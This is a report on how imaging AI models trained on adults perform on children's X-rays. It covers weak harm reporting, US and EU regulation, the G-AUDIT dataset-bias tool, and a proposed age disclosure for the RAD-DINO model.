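There appears to be no publicly documented case of a child being injured because an adult-trained imaging model made an error. The known failures come from tests. For example, Muringathuparambil and colleagues found MedGemma's errors on children's X-rays when they evaluated it in connection with a health AI datathon. They don't report that the errors affected anyone's treatment.

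Such errors may delay treatment if a model misses a disease, or lead to unnecessary antibiotics or more scans if it mistakes a child's normal anatomy for disease. Models that write reports can also invent findings. On one X-ray, MedGemma missed a swallowed object and described other abnormalities that the image didn't support. A busy doctor might trust such a report because it reads fluently.

The absence of documented cases isn't strong evidence of safety, because the systems for detecting harm are poor. The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports about AI devices and found that important fields were often blank. Many incidents may never be reported, especially if nobody realises that software contributed to a doctor's mistake.

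Clinical trials don't supply the missing information. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched trial registries and published research and found tests of patient outcomes for only three of the 1,357 devices. The search could have missed unregistered studies and companies' unpublished work.

Recall data are also hard to interpret, partly because a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt. Zapotoczny and colleagues list recalls for 31.4% of devices with general "all ages" labels and 4.0% of those labeled for adults. But their counts for the label groups add up to at most 80, compared with 136 for all devices, so the comparison between labels may not be reliable.

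### What the law requires and what experts advise

| Rule or recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to children |
|---|---|---|
| US device labelling regulations | Binding | No instructions on patients' ages |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Advice | Describe the patients in the data and report results by subgroup, including age |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Instructions must specify the target patient groups |
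| EU AI Act, rules on data | Law, but not yet applicable to AI in medical devices | Data must represent the intended patients |
| STANDING Together | Advice | Document which groups are in a dataset and which are missing |
| Radiology societies' guidance on children | Advice | Adult tools need separate evidence in children |

The FDA requires clinical validation of AI algorithms, but Brewster and colleagues note that companies don't have to disclose whether the validation included children. Unlike US drug regulations, the equivalent device regulations contain no instructions on labelling for children.

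The FDA recommends more disclosure than it requires. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies describe the demographics of their training and test data, though they can take another approach. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* describes a workshop where the FDA's device centre proposed a working definition of transparency that also includes information about the data. Participants discussed testing for bias by age.

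The EU's AI Act will impose firmer duties. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, with statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Article 9 requires them to consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect people under 18. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to as late as 2 August 2028.

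The Act's data rules depend on a system's intended purpose, so a company that sells a product for adults only may still not need representative data on children, even if hospitals are likely to use the product on children. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

In December 2024, the international project STANDING Together published 29 recommendations on health data. They address both the people who assemble datasets and the people who use them, which matters because a developer can't report patients' ages if an earlier team deleted them.

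The European Society of Paediatric Radiology has co-signed global guidance on AI. A 2026 review led by Amit Gupta of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences draws on this guidance, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing AI tools by age group, monitoring them once they are in use, and keeping radiologists responsible for checking their output. They advise against fully automatic reports on children until there is better evidence.

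### A tool for finding bias in datasets

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed a tool, G-AUDIT, that looks for misleading patterns in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works:

1. The user lists the recorded attributes of each image, such as the patient's age, the hospital and the year.
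2. The software measures each attribute's utility, or how much it reveals about the diagnosis.
3. A neural network tries to predict the attribute from the image alone. Its success determines the attribute's detectability.
4. The software ranks the attributes. One that scores highly on both measures is a possible shortcut, because a model could read it from the image and use it to guess the diagnosis.

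Utility is the mutual information between an attribute A and a diagnosis Y, adjusted for chance:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H measures uncertainty. It is zero if the attribute reveals nothing about the diagnosis. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and the network's prediction. If the disease itself changes the image, the software trains separate networks for sick and healthy patients, so that a network can't infer the attribute from the disease.

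Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on skin photographs, medical notes and intensive-care records. These are some of the results for a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, where the task was to separate malignant from benign conditions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
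| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image height probably indicate which camera or clinic took the photograph. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added a similarly predictive artificial mark to the training images, then reversed its link to the diagnosis in the test images. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real shortcut is usually harder to detect and seldom reverses completely.

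Age would probably be much easier to detect on chest X-rays, so G-AUDIT should readily flag a dataset that mixes sick children with healthy adults, as RSNA's does.

It is much less suited to finding a shortage of children. Suppose 20% of the adults and 80% of the children in a dataset have a disease. If half the patients are children, the unadjusted utility of knowing whether a patient is a child is 0.28 bits. If only 1% are children, it is 0.012 bits, because the attribute helps with so few patients. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the utility is zero no matter how few children there are.

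The tool also needs diagnostic labels, so it can audit the images used for adaptation but not an unlabelled pretraining collection. It needs recorded attributes as well, but a third of public imaging datasets include no ages, and the team had to leave out photographs with missing values. Someone with medical knowledge must then decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a misleading shortcut or a legitimate clue.

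### The case for fuller disclosure

Disclosure would let hospitals avoid some bad choices without waiting for better models. If a developer reported that no test patient was under two, a hospital could decide not to use the software on infants, or could test it on its own patients first. Disclosure would also show researchers which tests to run next. Cincinnati Children's reports that Erdman's team wants dataset owners to publish ages, ideally for each patient, and wants evidence from children before clinical use.

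Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest giving age its own structured field on device labels. For devices marketed for all ages, they want the FDA to require or strongly encourage results for children, or at least a strong justification for omitting them. This seems a sensible start, because the makers of these devices have already claimed that they suit children.

A developer can publish the number of patients in broad age bands and replace very small counts with "fewer than 10". Privacy is a serious objection to publishing each patient's exact age, because a child with a rare disease at a named hospital might be identifiable from that age and a scan. Several large X-ray collections already include ages, so privacy doesn't explain why the card for a model built on them has no age summary.

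Developers who did not receive every patient's age can still usefully report how many ages are missing. They could also use an age-predicting network to estimate how many images show young children, as long as they label the result as an estimate and check the network on images with known ages.

Cost is a stronger objection to requiring new tests than to publishing existing information. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence* lists the expense of removing identifying details, storing large image files and negotiating agreements between hospitals. The market for children's products is also small. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a median FDA review time of 162 days for devices with specific paediatric ages, compared with 134 days for others, and warn that requiring more evidence could discourage investment. If companies responded by labelling everything for adults only, doctors might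 use more devices off-label. Reporting the ages of patients already in a test avoids most of these problems.

Results from very small groups can mislead. Instead of hiding them, a developer can give the raw count with a confidence interval, or report that the group was too small to assess.

### A sample disclosure for RAD-DINO

The sample below shows how much is missing even for a well-studied model. PromptLayer's *rad-dino* lists 882,775 X-rays from five public collections in the released model's training set. The original paper gives 838,000, so the released version may differ from the one its developers tested.

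The share of children in the pretraining data is not reported, but it can be roughly estimated for four of the five sources. According to Muringathuparambil and colleagues, children make up under 1% of MIMIC-CXR, under 2% of CheXpert, under 1% of ChestX-ray14 and about 3% of PadChest. At those rates, the full collections would contain at most about 14,000 images of children out of 873,000, or 1.6%. The true share is probably lower, since the youngest listed patient in CheXpert's frontal X-rays is 18. The estimate excludes the fifth source, the Brazilian collection BRAX.

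The test results come from the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues, not from Microsoft.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays |
| Permitted use | Research only; not for clinical practice |
| Pretraining images | 882,775, from five public collections in three countries |
| Ages of pretraining patients | Not reported |
| Share of children in pretraining | Not reported; roughly 1.6% or less in four of the five sources |
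| Number of infants under two in pretraining | Not reported |
| Sex and ethnicity of pretraining patients | Not reported |
| Images used for adaptation in the test | 11,894 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, after removal of known children; most ages missing |
| Children's images used for testing | 1,397 X-rays from one hospital in Vietnam; patients aged 10 or under |
| Average AUROC over five labels, linear probing | 0.923 in adults; 0.792 in children |
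| Average precision, linear probing | 0.64 in adults; 0.25 in children |
| Confidence interval reflecting the choice of test children | Not reported |
| Results by age band within childhood | Not reported |
| Results for ages 11 to 17 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate in children at a fixed threshold | Not reported |
| Calibration in children | Not reported |
| Number of radiologists who labelled each child's X-ray | One |
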